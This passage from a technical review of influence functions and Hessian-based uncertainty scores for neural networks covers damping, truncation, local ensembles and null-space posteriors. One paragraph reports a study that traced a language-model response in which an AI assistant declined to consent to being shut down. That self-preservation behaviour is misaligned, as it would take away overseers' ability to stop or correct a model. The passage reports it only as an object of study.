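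The other two gaps are harder to dismiss. When a network has many equally good solutions, the random start helps determine which one it reaches. The damping gap depends on $\lambda$, which the user chooses. In Bae and colleagues' experiments, raising $\lambda$ reduced the linearisation and solver errors but widened the damping gap.

Agreement with the PBRF therefore can't show which $\lambda$ to use, because $\lambda$ is part of the PBRF's definition. As $\lambda$ grows, the influence estimate and the PBRF both shrink toward zero and agree more closely, but the change they describe matters less. Judging whether a value of $\lambda$ is good requires an outside standard, such as actual retraining. *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (2026) reports a retraining test on small image classifiers that removed groups of examples and varied the EK-FAC damping from 0.005 to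 0.1. The rank correlation with retraining stayed nearly constant for two of the four estimators and was somewhat less stable for the other two.

### Influence in large language models

Retraining a large language model for each deleted text would take far too much compute, so Grosse and colleagues checked their estimates against the PBRF. For a model with 810 million parameters, they approximated the PBRF with many steps of the Adam optimiser and compared it with influence estimates for 500 training sequences. EK-FAC was about as accurate as LiSSA, and both did better than the plain inner product of the two gradients, which leaves out the inverse. In their tests on smaller networks, EK-FAC was also orders of magnitude faster than LiSSA at producing estimates for several outputs.

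They then searched at least 10 million training sequences for those that most raised the probability of a given response. In one response, an AI assistant declined to consent to being shut down. For the 810-million-parameter model, the top sequences shared words such as "continue" and "existing" with this response but had little to do with its meaning. For the 52-billion-parameter model, the top sequences were related to the response in theme.

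No single training sequence had much influence on a response. An influence of 1 means one more copy of the sequence would multiply the probability of the whole response by about 2.7. Scores above 0.1 were rare, and no sequence scored above 1 for any of the eight responses that Grosse and colleagues plotted. In the 22-billion-parameter model, the top 1% of sequences accounted for 12% to 52% of the total positive influence, depending on the response.

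Grosse and colleagues expect the PBRF to miss large reorganisations of a network during training because it stays close to the final parameters, and they did not test how well it captures the training process. They also computed influence only through the feed-forward layers, which hold most of the weights. The thematic matches make the influence scores plausible, but they don't show that removing those texts before training would have changed the response.

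Other researchers have since adopted the PBRF as the target. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) uses it as the basis for tracing grammatical knowledge to training sentences. *Steering by Influence* (Dixon, Roberts and Quinzan, 2026) uses damped EK-FAC scores to choose which examples should guide changes to a model's internal activations. A local estimate is appropriate for that purpose because nobody intends to retrain the model.

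### Keeping only the leading eigenvectors

Truncation is the main alternative to damping. The user finds the eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues, inverts the Hessian in the space they span, and treats the inverse as zero in every other direction. *Scaling Up Influence Functions* (Schioppa, Zablotskaia and colleagues, 2021) uses the Arnoldi iteration to find these eigenvectors. The iteration starts from a random vector, repeatedly multiplies by the Hessian, and makes each new vector perpendicular to the earlier ones. The resulting vectors span a small space that contains good approximations to the leading eigenvectors.

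The argument for truncation is that small eigenvalues contribute mostly noise. Suppose the user wants $y=H^{-1}g$ but has measured $H+E$, where $E$ is a random error with mean zero. The computed answer $y+e$ satisfies $(H+E)(y+e)=g$. Subtracting $Hy=g$ and dropping the product $Ee$ leaves $e\approx-H^{-1}Ey$. Along the eigenvector $u_j$, this is

$$u_j^{\top}e\approx-\frac{1}{s_j}\,u_j^{\top}Ey.$$

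If the measurement error is equally large in all directions, the variance of the answer along $u_j$ is proportional to $1/s_j^2$. The variance is therefore 100 million times larger at a curvature of 0.01 than at a curvature of 100. The approximation fails once the error is as large as the curvature, so for the flattest directions we can conclude from the formula only that the answer is unreliable.

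Schioppa and colleagues also prove that dropping directions with small eigenvalues barely changes the quadratic that the influence estimate minimises. This argument is weaker because it concerns the training loss, while an auditor cares about predictions. In the two-parameter model, a shift of 10 in the flat coordinate changes the training loss by only 0.5 but can change a test prediction by 10. With truncation, the estimated influence on that prediction would be zero. Damping at least keeps the flat direction in the sum, with a factor of at most $1/\lambda$.

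Schioppa and colleagues tested truncation on a network of 3,000 parameters, small enough that they could compute its exact Hessian. They trained it on handwritten digits with a fifth of the labels randomised, then looked for the wrong labels by ranking images by self-influence, the influence of each image on its own loss. They found the wrong labels more reliably with truncation, given enough eigenvectors, than with the exact inverse, probably because the exact Hessian had eigenvalues close to zero.

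In larger networks, the benefit of using curvature depended on the task. The table gives the average precision for finding corrupted examples, which is 1 if every corrupted example ranks above every clean one. Random projection ignores curvature and approximates the plain gradient product.

| Task | Directions kept | Leading eigenvectors | Random projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, 800,000 parameters | 100 | 0.929 | 0.939 |
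| German–English translation | 20 | 0.544 | 0.280 |
| Fine-tuned vision transformer, 300 million parameters | 10 | 0.570 | 0.590 |

Truncation clearly helped only in translation, where it was also useful for cleaning data. Schioppa and colleagues got a BLEU score of 30.8 by training on the 10% of a noisy web corpus with the lowest self-influence, compared with 28.6 for random projection and 17.8 for the whole corpus. They suggest that gradient similarity may be enough for the other two tasks. But those tasks are weak tests of the inverse Hessian, because a mislabelled example usually has a large gradient, which is enough to give it a high self-influence.

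### Negative eigenvalues

Damping makes a Hessian with negative eigenvalues positive definite only if $\lambda$ is larger than the magnitude of the most negative one. In *Theoretical and Practical Perspectives on what Influence Functions Do* (Schioppa, Filippova and colleagues, 2023), the regularisation for a ResNet was around 0.0001, while the smallest eigenvalue was about −5, so damping left it almost unchanged. A damping above 5 would make the matrix positive definite, but it would also make all curvatures much smaller than 5 nearly indistinguishable. LiSSA diverges on such a matrix. With $\eta=0.01$, each step multiplies the error in the direction of the −5 eigenvalue by 1.05, and after 1,000 steps the factor on the gradient is about $3\times10^{20}$ instead of −0.2.

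The usual reply is to replace the Hessian with the GGN, which has no negative eigenvalues, so any positive $\lambda$ is enough. Bae and colleagues can justify this because the GGN is the correct matrix for the PBRF, but someone who wants the effect of retraining has no such justification. The choice made little difference in their tests on four small networks. Correlations with the PBRF were between 0.90 and 0.98 with the GGN and between 0.85 and 0.98 with the full Hessian. These tests don't show whether the choice would matter for a ResNet with an eigenvalue of −5.

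Schioppa, Filippova and colleagues prefer truncation. They hold the parameters fixed in the directions where the Hessian is singular and keep the eigenvalues that are largest in absolute value. These can include negative ones, since inverting an eigenvalue such as −5 causes no numerical trouble. They also prove that the influence formula requires only an invertible Hessian, not a convex loss, but retraining is not guaranteed to reach the nearby solution that the formula describes.

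Their analysis of training explains why it often doesn't. Let $z_t$ be the derivative of the parameters at step $t$ with respect to the weight of example $i$. Differentiating one step of gradient descent gives

$$z_{t+1}=(I-\eta H_t)z_t-\eta\nabla\ell_i(\theta_t),$$

where $H_t$ is the Hessian at step $t$. With a constant Hessian and gradient, this is the LiSSA recursion with the opposite sign. *On Implicit Bias in Overparameterized Bilevel Optimization* (2022) makes the same connection between a truncated series and a limited number of training steps on a quadratic loss. In a direction of positive curvature, $z_t$ settles down if the step size is small enough. If the curvature stays at −5 and $\eta=0.01$, it grows by at least 5% per step, or about 130-fold in 100 steps. The two training runs then move too far apart for a first-order estimate.

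In experiments with ResNet and the language model BERT, Schioppa, Filippova and colleagues found that influence estimates predicted the effect of changing the loss for a limited number of training steps, then lost accuracy. They conclude that the estimates are valid for brief fine-tuning, and used this to correct wrong predictions by taking a few training steps on influential examples. Their conclusion fits with the PBRF, which also stays close to the trained network. An auditor who wants to know how the network would have turned out without some of its training data needs other evidence.

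### When damping exceeds most eigenvalues

A different objection applies when $\lambda$ is large. The damped inverse is close to $1/\lambda$ wherever the curvature is much smaller than $\lambda$, so it no longer corrects for curvature there. Dixon and colleagues note that the influence score reduces to plain gradient similarity as $\lambda$ goes to infinity. If $\lambda$ exceeds most of the eigenvalues, the score already behaves this way in most directions.

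The few steep directions still matter because gradients tend to be largest there. In the two-parameter model, a training example's gradient is 100 times as long in the steep direction as in the flat one, so the plain gradient product mostly reflects the steep direction. With $\lambda=1$, the damped inverse divides the steep component by 101 and the flat component by 1.01, which makes them equal in length. The same effect may explain a result that Grosse and colleagues found with their 810-million-parameter model. The training sequences that EK-FAC ranked highest clearly shared words with the text in question, while those that the gradient product ranked highest had no noticeable connection to it.

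## Second view: the flat directions are the uncertainty

Damping limits what the flat directions contribute to an estimate, and truncation removes them. Madras and colleagues instead remove the steep directions and keep the flat ones. They want to test whether a prediction is underdetermined, meaning that it changes along directions the data barely constrain.

The idea comes from ensembles. Training the same network from several random seeds and comparing the predictions has worked very well as a measure of uncertainty. Only the seed differs between runs, so any disagreement comes from what the data didn't determine. But an ensemble of 20 networks takes 20 training runs, and Madras and colleagues wanted a score that needs only one.

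### The local ensemble score

Sort the Hessian's eigenvectors by the size of their eigenvalues, ignoring signs. Treat the first $m$ as steep and the others as flat. Now perturb the trained parameters by a random step with mean zero and covariance $\varepsilon I$, and keep only the part of the step that lies in the flat directions. The training loss barely changes, so the perturbed networks form a local ensemble, a cloud of nearly equivalent models around the trained one. To first order, the variance of their predictions at an input with gradient $g$ is

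$$\varepsilon\sum_{j>m}(u_j^{\top}g)^2.$$

The score is the square root of this sum without the arbitrary constant $\varepsilon$:

$$\mathcal E_m(x)=\sqrt{\sum_{j>m}(u_j^{\top}g)^2}=\sqrt{\|g\|^2-\sum_{j\le m}(u_j^{\top}g)^2}.$$

It is the length of the prediction's gradient after removing its steep components. The second form is the practical one because it requires only the $m$ steep eigenvectors, not the millions of flat ones.

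When $m=1$ in the two-parameter model with curvatures 100 and 0.01, a test input whose gradient has length 1 scores 1 if the gradient points along the flat direction and 0 if it points along the steep one. The four training inputs score 0.05 each, although their gradients have length about 5. Underestimating the curvature of 0.01 as 0.001 would multiply the undamped Laplace variance in the flat direction by ten, but it would not change the score because its formula contains no eigenvalues.

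Errors in the eigenvectors still matter. If the estimated steep direction is off by 0.01 radians, a training input's score can double from 0.05 to 0.1 or drop to zero.

### How badly the inverse formulas break down

Madras and colleagues argue that Laplace and influence estimates fail under underdetermination because they divide by the small eigenvalues. Their formula for influence contains a slip, however. It equates the influence of an example on the parameters, which is a vector, with a sum of squares divided by $s_j^2$. The correct expressions are

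$$-H^{-1}\nabla\ell_i=-\sum_j\frac{u_j^{\top}\nabla\ell_i}{s_j}\,u_j,\qquad \|H^{-1}\nabla\ell_i\|^2=\sum_j\frac{(u_j^{\top}\nabla\ell_i)^2}{s_j^2}.$$

Influence therefore scales as $1/s$, and only its squared length scales as $1/s^2$.

The denominators also make the problem look worse than it is, because training gradients are small along flat directions. For squared loss with the GGN, the influence along $u_j$ is at most the example's error divided by $\sqrt{s_j}$. In the two-parameter model, deleting an example with an error of 1 moves the flat coordinate by 5, even though $1/s$ is 100.

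Undamped estimates become unreliable as the curvature goes to zero, but Madras and colleagues never measured how much this matters in practice. They compared their score with nearest-neighbour distances and with the network's own confidence. Neither the main text nor the appendix includes a Laplace approximation or a resampling estimate, so only the algebra supports their claim that those methods break down.

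### Lanczos iteration and the choice of $m$

Madras and colleagues find the steep eigenvectors with the Lanczos iteration. Like the Arnoldi iteration, it repeatedly multiplies a vector by the Hessian and removes the components along earlier vectors. Multiplication stretches each component by its eigenvalue, so the steep directions quickly dominate. In the two-parameter model, one multiplication turns $(1,1)$ into $(100,0.01)$.

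Because the Hessian is symmetric, each product overlaps, in exact arithmetic, with only two of the vectors so far: the current one and the one before it. Projected onto these vectors, the Hessian becomes a small matrix with non-zero entries only on the diagonal and next to it. Its eigenvectors are easy to compute and, when mapped back to the original space, approximate the steepest directions.

Rounding errors make new vectors drift back toward eigenvectors that the iteration has already found, so it returns the same eigenvector several times. Madras and colleagues prevent this by subtracting from each new vector its components along all earlier ones, twice per step, which requires keeping all those vectors in memory. For one image classifier, they stored 3,000 vectors of 1.37 million numbers each, or about 16 gigabytes at four bytes per number.

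If $m$ is too small, the score includes well-constrained directions among the flat ones and overstates the uncertainty. If $m$ is too large, the score leaves out directions that the data do not constrain. Madras and colleagues recommend the smallest $m$ for which the loss is flat in all the remaining directions, but leave developing a test for this to future work. Trying several values takes little extra computation, because the vectors computed for a large $m$ can be reused for every smaller one.

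A suitable $m$ is easy to identify when the spectrum has a clear gap between large and small eigenvalues, as Kempkes, Spiegelberg and colleagues (2025) point out in *Detecting underdetermination in parameterized quantum circuits*. The language model that Meterez and colleagues measured had no such gap in its tail. In *Hessian-based toolbox for reliable and interpretable machine learning in physics*, Dawid, Huembeli and colleagues (2021) instead used the smallest $m$ at which the scores of all their test inputs began to settle, which was 12 for a network of 720 parameters. In larger networks, memory often limits $m$, and Madras and colleagues note that a larger $m$ would have improved some of their results.

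### Comparison with retrained networks

The most direct test compares the score with the disagreement between separately trained networks. Madras and colleagues trained 20 networks on each of four tabular data sets, varying only the random seed. At each test input, they compared the standard deviation of the 20 predictions with the average of the 20 networks' scores.

| Data set | Correlation |
|---|---|
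| Boston house prices | 0.76 |
| Diabetes | 0.50 |
| Abalone | 0.76 |
| Wine quality | 0.87 |

They attribute the weak result for diabetes to noisier data. The comparison slightly favours the method, because averaging over 20 networks smooths out errors in the individual scores. Someone auditing a single network has only one score per input.

Kempkes and colleagues repeated the test with parameterized quantum circuits, which are quantum computer programs with adjustable rotation angles that serve as weights. They trained 20 small circuits to distinguish two species of iris and found a correlation of 0.86. They did not expect a perfect match, because regions of high loss may separate the 20 solutions, while the score describes only the area around each one.

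Madras and colleagues tested the score on a one-dimensional example. They trained small networks on noisy samples of $\sin 4x$, with $x$ between −1 and 0 or between 1 and 2, then tested them on inputs from −3 to 4. The networks disagreed most below −1 and above 2, and less in the gap between 0 and 1. With only two eigenvectors removed, the score from one network separated inputs outside the training ranges from those inside with an AUROC above 0.9. Removing ten worked best, even though some of the estimated eigenvectors were far from the true ones.

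### Tests with deliberate blind spots

Madras and colleagues also built data sets in which they knew what the training data did not determine. In one experiment, they added a feature that was a weighted average of two existing ones, $\tilde x=\beta x_i+(1-\beta)x_j$. A network can shift weight from $\tilde x$ to $x_i$ and $x_j$ without changing any training prediction, so the training data do not determine how it should divide the weight among the three features. For some test inputs, they drew $\tilde x$ independently of the other two features. Each feature still had an ordinary value, but the predictions now depended on how the network had divided the weight.

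On the wine data, local ensembles detected these inputs better than three nearest-neighbour methods, however many features the researchers added. They still did so with moderate noise in the new features, and results on the other three data sets were similar. These results are the best evidence for the method, because the researchers created the flat directions themselves and the score detected the inputs that depended on them.

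The results were much less consistent on CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces with 40 yes-or-no annotations per image. Madras and colleagues trained classifiers to predict one annotation ("male" or "attractive") using only images in which it matched a second one ("eyeglasses" or "wearing hat"), so a network could learn either feature. They then tested whether the score could detect test images in which the two annotations differed.

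Madras and colleagues computed the score using either the gradient of the prediction or the gradient of the loss. The loss depends on the label, which is unknown at test time, so for the loss version they computed the score for each possible label and took the minimum. The table gives the AUC.

| Method | Male, eyeglasses | Male, hat | Attractive, eyeglasses | Attractive, hat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
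| Local ensembles, loss gradient | 0.770 | 0.684 | 0.454 | 0.456 |
| Local ensembles, prediction gradient | 0.364 | 0.544 | 0.519 | 0.582 |
| Network's confidence | 0.738 | 0.677 | 0.461 | 0.433 |
| Best nearest-neighbour method | 0.589 | 0.578 | 0.521 | 0.547 |

The loss gradient worked for "male" but was worse than chance for "attractive". The prediction gradient did best in the last column and was far below chance in the first. Someone without test labels would not know which version to use.

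The loss-gradient scores also closely follow the network's confidence. Madras and colleagues suggest that this is because the loss gradient is the prediction gradient multiplied by the derivative of the loss with respect to the output, which is largest when the network is least confident. Much of the score's success in the first two columns may therefore come from confidence, which can be computed without a Hessian. The score beat confidence by 0.032 in one task and 0.007 in the other, and projecting out the steep directions can account for only part of that gain.

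The classifiers' errors suggest that predictions can also be wrong without varying much across the local ensemble. The classifiers misclassified 1% to 6% of the images in which the annotations matched, but 90% to 98% of those in which the annotations differed. They had almost always learned to recognise the glasses or the hat. The data didn't determine which feature to use, but nearby parameter settings probably use the same one.

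In a final experiment, Madras and colleagues used the score to choose which images to label next. They started with 20 labelled images of digits or clothing, and in each round added the ten highest-scoring images from a random pool of 500. This reduced the error faster than choosing images at random. Random choice is a weak baseline, though, and they did not compare the score with simpler rules such as choosing the images about which the network was least confident.

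Dawid and colleagues applied the score to a network that sorts quantum states of a chain of particles into two phases. They scrambled the entries of some test inputs, and every scrambled input scored well above its neighbours. A loss computed from the network's own predicted labels did not flag several of them, and the network was more confident about one scrambled input than about its normal neighbours. Dawid and colleagues also applied resampling uncertainty estimation to the same physical problem, but they used it to locate the transition between phases, so the two methods were not compared on the same task.

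### The null-space posterior

The local ensemble score also follows from the linearised Laplace approximation when the label noise goes to zero. Take a model that is linear in its parameters, with noise of variance $\sigma^2$ and prior precision $\lambda$. If $s_j$ are the GGN's eigenvalues for noise of variance 1, the posterior covariance is

$$\sum_j\frac{1}{s_j/\sigma^2+\lambda}\,u_ju_j^{\top}.$$

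As $\sigma^2$ goes to zero, the fraction goes to zero in every direction with $s_j>0$. Where $s_j=0$, it stays at $1/\lambda$. The limit is therefore

$$\frac1\lambda P_0,\qquad P_0=\sum_{j:\,s_j=0}u_ju_j^{\top}.$$

The matrix $P_0$ projects onto the null space, the set of directions in which the curvature is exactly zero. The variance of a prediction is $\|P_0g\|^2/\lambda$. This equals the squared local ensemble score divided by $\lambda$ if only directions of zero curvature count as flat. If the trained network fits its data exactly, the Gaussian stays centred on the trained parameters.

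For the straight line $\theta_1x+\theta_2$ with one data point at $x=\tfrac13$ and $\lambda=1$, the null-space posterior gives a variance of 0 at the data point and 84 at $x=10$. Linearised Laplace with noise of variance 1 gives 0.53 and 92 at the same points. The relative difference between the methods is small where the data barely constrain the prediction, and it matters most near the data.

Miani, Roy and Hauberg (2024) proposed this posterior for neural networks in *Bayes without Underfitting*, using the linearised network and the GGN, to prevent Bayesian averaging from worsening a good fit. A step in the null space does not change the linearised predictions on the training data, so those predictions have zero variance and their posterior mean equals the trained network's output. For a new input, the variance is positive whenever the network's gradient at that input is not a linear combination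 of the training gradients.

Miani and colleagues also argue that linearised Laplace underfits, but they prove only that its variance is positive at training inputs. They define underfitting as a difference between the average prediction and that of the trained network. By that definition, linearised Laplace does not underfit in regression, because the average of a linear function over a Gaussian is its value at the Gaussian's mean. Some variance at the training inputs is also correct when labels are noisy, so the guarantee of zero variance there is an advantage only if the labels are close to noiseless, as they assume.

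### Alternating projections

A direct formula for the projection requires inverting a matrix with one row for each pair of training example and output. For 50,000 images and ten classes, that matrix would take up a terabyte. Miani and colleagues avoid this matrix by splitting the training data into batches. The GGN is a sum of one matrix per batch, and none of these matrices has negative eigenvalues, so a direction has zero curvature in the sum only if it has zero curvature in every batch. The null space of the GGN is therefore the intersection of the batches' null spaces.

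Projecting onto the null space of a single batch requires only a small inverse. If the rows of $M_b$ are the output gradients for batch $b$, the projection is

$$I-M_b^{\top}(M_bM_b^{\top})^{-1}M_b.$$

The algorithm draws a random vector from the prior and repeatedly applies each batch's projection in turn. John von Neumann proved in 1949 that this converges to the projection onto the intersection of the subspaces. Adding the result to the trained parameters gives a sample from the posterior. The method never stores eigenvectors, and each pass through the batches takes about as long as an ordinary training pass.

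Ill-conditioning still slows convergence, however. In the two-parameter model, the four training examples together constrain both directions, so the exact null space contains only the zero vector. But each example alone leaves a line unconstrained, and that line nearly coincides with the flat direction. With one example per batch, each pass shrinks the component along the flat direction by only about 0.04%. After 100 passes, 96% of it remains, and reducing it to 5% takes about 7,500 passes. Stopping early therefore leaves slightly constrained directions almost free, much as stopping LiSSA early adds damping.

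For networks with many outputs, Miani and colleagues offer a version that needs less computation and preserves the loss on each training example instead of every output. It has one constraint per example, so its null space is larger and includes directions that change the outputs. On CIFAR-10, this lowered accuracy from 89.4% to 85.5% and raised the negative log-likelihood from 0.42 to 2.64. They report that it improved calibration, but their figures are hard to interpret. The calibration error they report for the trained network is 0.70, but with 89% accuracy and 95% average confidence, it could be at most about 0.15 under the usual definition.

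### Sketched Lanczos

Local ensembles must store all $m$ eigenvectors in memory. *Sketched Lanczos uncertainty score* (Miani, Beretta and Hauberg, 2024) reduces the memory needed by compressing the vectors with a sketch, a random matrix that maps a vector of $d$ numbers to a much shorter one while approximately preserving lengths and inner products. This sketch flips the signs of random entries, takes a Fourier transform to spread the information evenly, and keeps a random subset of the results.

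Lanczos needs only its last few vectors to produce the next, so the algorithm sketches each vector and then discards the original. Without the full vectors, it cannot correct their loss of perpendicularity as it goes along. Instead it makes the short vectors perpendicular at the end, and Miani and colleagues prove that this gives nearly the same result as doing it before sketching. If $S$ is the sketch and $U_S$ contains the corrected short vectors, the squared score for one output is

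$$\|g\|^2-\|U_S^{\top}Sg\|^2.$$

For a CIFAR-10 network with 272,378 parameters, 81 sketched vectors of length 10,000 fit in the memory needed for three full vectors. The required sketch length grows only logarithmically with the number of parameters, so sketching saves proportionally more memory for larger networks.

The score is a difference between two numbers that may be almost equal, so a small error in either can be large relative to the score. The sketching error is roughly a fraction $\sqrt{m/k}$ of the gradient's whole squared length for a sketch of length $k$, or 9% in this example. In the two-parameter model, the flat part of a training gradient accounts for only a ten-thousandth of its squared length, so an error of that size would be far larger than the flat part. Sketching is therefore better at detecting inputs with large flat components than at ranking inputs that resemble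 the training data. It also yields only variances, not parameter samples from the posterior.

### Results against Laplace and ensembles

*Bayes without Underfitting* includes the comparison missing from the original work on local ensembles. Miani and colleagues trained a network with four million parameters on CelebA, leaving out three groups of faces, and tested how well each method detected the missing groups and photographs of food. Each method's memory was limited to the equivalent of 300 parameter vectors. The table gives the AUROC.

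| Method | Bald | Eyeglasses | Moustache | Food |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Null-space posterior, alternating projections | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.958 |
| Linearised Laplace, Lanczos | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.64 | 0.954 |
| Local ensembles | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.63 | 0.951 |
| Sketched Lanczos | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.64 | 0.953 |
| Linearised Laplace, diagonal | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.45 | 0.797 |
| Ensemble of trained networks | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.61 | 0.957 |
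| Largest raw output | 0.32 | 0.57 | 0.40 | 0.959 |

Linearised Laplace did not break down. It scored within 0.01 of local ensembles on all four tasks, and on most of them the difference was no larger than the variation between training runs. The crude diagonal approximation did far worse, so how well a method represents the curvature mattered much more than whether it inverts the eigenvalues.

The formulas explain the agreement. Multiplying the linearised Laplace variance by $\lambda$ does not change how it ranks inputs, and gives

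$$\sum_j\frac{\lambda}{s_j+\lambda}(u_j^{\top}g)^2.$$

This is the square of a local ensemble score, with a gradual cut-off instead of an abrupt one. If all the stored eigenvectors have eigenvalues far above $\lambda$, both methods remove them almost completely and treat every other direction as free. The objection by Madras and colleagues therefore applies to an undamped inverse, but only weakly to linearised Laplace with a prior.

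*Sketched Lanczos uncertainty score* tested methods with memory for only three vectors. On three small networks, linearised Laplace and local ensembles had identical scores after rounding. Both had an AUROC of 0.67 for telling CIFAR-10 photographs from house numbers. The sketched score reached 0.76 because it could remove more of the steep directions. An ensemble of three networks, which uses the same memory, scored 0.46.

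The ranking was reversed on a small digit classifier, when the methods had to tell digits from pictures of clothing. Linearised Laplace and local ensembles both scored 0.27 and the sketched version scored 0.26, so they usually rated the clothing as less uncertain than the digits. The ensemble and diagonal Laplace both scored 0.94. Removing only three of 15,910 directions leaves a score that is nearly the full length of the gradient, and clothing may have produced shorter gradients. Sketching allowed 45 directions to be removed, which did not help with clothing but raised the score for unfamiliar handwritten characters from 0.30 to 0.42.

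### Slightly constrained directions

Local ensembles and the null-space posterior replace the gradual effect of $\lambda$ with a hard cut-off. The table shows the share of the prior variance that each method leaves in a direction when the noise variance is 1.

| Curvature | Linearised Laplace, $\lambda=1$ | Local ensembles, cut-off at 0.1 | Null-space posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01 | 0 | 0 |
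| 1 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The third row shows the flat direction of the two-parameter model. Local ensembles treat it as free, and the null-space posterior treats it as known exactly. The data alone determine it with a standard deviation of 10. Miani and colleagues prove that the null-space posterior's covariance differs from that of linearised Laplace by at most $1/(\tau+\lambda)$, where $\tau$ is the smallest non-zero eigenvalue. The bound here is 0.99, nearly the whole prior variance of 1, and it guarantees similarly little for a network with a long tail of small eigenvalues.

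They can reply that treating the flat coordinate as known is reasonable when the noise is small enough. If the noise variance were 0.0001 instead of 1, the same data would determine the coordinate with a standard deviation of 0.1. They recommend the method only for data with little noise, such as labelled photographs, and say that its use on noisy data is unresolved.

Small curvature may reflect a classifier's confidence instead of a lack of data, but this objection does not apply to an exact null space. Confidence cannot turn a positive eigenvalue into zero as long as no probability reaches exactly 0 or 1, so the null space depends only on the directions of the training gradients.

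This advantage requires a null space, which only a network with more parameters than constraints is sure to have. Miani and colleagues' largest network, an image classifier trained on ImageNet, has 28 million parameters. A million images with 1,000 classes give up to a billion constraints, so they used the version that preserves only the loss, which has a million constraints. This version improved the AUROC for detecting pictures of places from 0.751 to 0.756, but accuracy fell from 72.6% to 71.6%.

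### A score without units

The local ensemble score ranks inputs but does not provide an error bar. Its constant $\varepsilon$ is arbitrary, and a score of 0.1 may be harmless in one network and alarming in another. The null-space posterior has the same problem because $\lambda$, which scales every variance by the same factor, is also arbitrary.

An auditor who only has to choose which predictions to check by hand can set a threshold using held-out data. Someone who needs probabilities has to choose $\lambda$. Maximising the marginal likelihood gives

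$$\lambda=\frac{r}{\|\hat\theta\|^2},$$

where $r$ is the number of directions with non-zero curvature. (Miani and colleagues print the reciprocal, which is the prior variance.) This is MacKay's condition with every constrained direction counted as fully determined, however small its curvature. It avoids a numerical search, but the well-determined weights still set the variance in the free directions.

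### Solutions far from the trained network

The two methods cover only the area around one trained network, while new training runs may reach distant solutions that predict differently. Madras and colleagues accept that local ensembles cannot fully replace trained ones for this reason. Their correlations with retrained networks are also low enough to allow for such differences. A correlation of 0.87 accounts for about three quarters of the variation in the networks' disagreement, and one of 0.50 for only a quarter.

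Supporters of this view reply that a local ensemble can be useful without containing every alternative. If nearby networks fit the training data equally well but disagree about an input, the data do not determine the prediction. A high score is therefore good evidence of underdetermination, as long as the directions treated as flat really are flat. A low score is weaker evidence that the prediction is safe, because a distant solution may fit the data just as well and give a different answer.

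## Third view: estimate without inverting the Hessian

Researchers who distrust the quadratic approximation itself avoid the inverse Hessian either by sampling parameters and measuring how the actual losses vary together, or by differentiating through the training run.

### A loss with no curvature at its minimum

Suppose a model with one parameter predicts $\theta^2$ for every input, all $n$ labels are 0, and the loss on each example is the squared error. The training loss is then $n\theta^4$. Its second derivative, $12n\theta^2$, is zero at the minimum, $\theta=0, however large $n$ is. With a Gaussian prior of variance 1, the Laplace approximation is therefore the same as the prior, with a standard deviation of 1. But when $n=10{,}000$, the loss at $\theta=1$ is 10,000, so the data nearly rule out that value.

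The true posterior is proportional to $\exp(-n\theta^4-\theta^2/2)$. The prior hardly matters here, and without it the variance is

$$\mathrm{Var}[\theta]\approx\frac{\Gamma(3/4)}{\Gamma(1/4)}\,\frac{1}{\sqrt n}\approx\frac{0.338}{\sqrt n},$$

where $\Gamma$ is the gamma function. For $n=10{,}000$, the standard deviation is about 0.058, so the Laplace approximation is 17 times too wide. Halving the true standard deviation takes 16 times as much data, compared with four times in an ordinary model.

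In the same model, influence functions give too small an answer. The gradient of the prediction, $2\theta$, is zero at the minimum, so the damped influence of every example on the prediction is zero. But adding one example with label 1 moves the best $\theta$ to 0.01 or $-0.01$ and raises the prediction from 0 to 0.0001. The shift in $\theta$ scales with the square root of the new example's weight, which has no finite derivative at zero.

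The factor of 17 is a worst case because it requires the curvature to be exactly zero. If noise makes the labels average $-0.01$, the loss gains a quadratic term, and the Laplace standard deviation becomes 0.050, close to the true 0.042. If the labels average $+0.01$, the loss has two minima, at $\theta=0.1$ and $\theta=-0.1$, and the Laplace approximation covers only one.

This model is singular because $\theta$ and $-\theta$ give the same predictions and the Fisher information is zero at $\theta=0$. Sumio Watanabe, who developed the theory of singular models, showed that the usual rule for measuring complexity also fails for them. In a regular model with $d$ parameters, the negative log marginal likelihood exceeds the best-fit loss by about $\tfrac d2\log n$. In a singular model, the leading term of this excess is $c\log n$, where $c$ is the learning coefficient. It measures how fast the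 set of parameters within $\varepsilon$ of the lowest average loss shrinks as $\varepsilon$ falls, since the volume of that set scales roughly as $\varepsilon^c$. For $\theta^4$, the set is an interval of length $2\varepsilon^{1/4}$, so $c=\tfrac14$.

The table compares three losses at $n=10{,}000$, with the same prior. The penalty is the negative log marginal likelihood minus the best-fit loss, including the constant terms.

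| Training loss | Learning coefficient | True penalty | Laplace penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| $n\theta^2$ | 1/2 | 4.95 | 4.95 |
| $n\theta^4$ | 1/4 | 2.63 | 0 |
| 0 for every $\theta$ | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The Laplace approximation treats a parameter with a quartic loss the same as one that the data don't constrain. This error also affects any prior precision set by maximising the Laplace marginal likelihood.

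### Influence as a covariance of losses

Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, replace the single trained network with a distribution over parameters. Give example $k$ the weight $w_k$, and let the probability of $\theta$ be proportional to $\exp(-\sum_k w_k\ell_k(\theta))$ times a prior. For any measurement $\phi(\theta)$, such as the loss on a test example, the Bayesian influence of example $i$ is the derivative of the average of $\phi$ with respect to $w_i$. Raising $w_i$ lowers the probability of parameters with a high $\ell_i$. Differentiating the average, including its normalising constant, gives

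$$\frac{\partial}{\partial w_i}\mathbb E[\phi]=-\mathbb E[\phi\,\ell_i]+\mathbb E[\phi]\,\mathbb E[\ell_i]=-\mathrm{Cov}(\phi,\ell_i).$$

If the losses on a training example and a test example tend to rise and fall together across plausible parameters, giving the training example more weight lowers the test loss. The formula is exact and contains no derivatives of the loss. In the quartic model, it gives an influence of 0.000027 on the average prediction for a new example with label 1. This is nonzero but smaller than the 0.0001 change in the best fit, because an average over the posterior responds differently from its peak.

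Nobody can sample the full posterior of a large network, and an auditor usually wants to know about one trained network anyway. Kreer and colleagues therefore replace the prior with a Gaussian centred on the trained parameters:

$$p_\gamma(\theta)\propto\exp\left(-\sum_{k=1}^n\ell_k(\theta)-\frac{\gamma}{2}\|\theta-\hat\theta\|^2\right).$$

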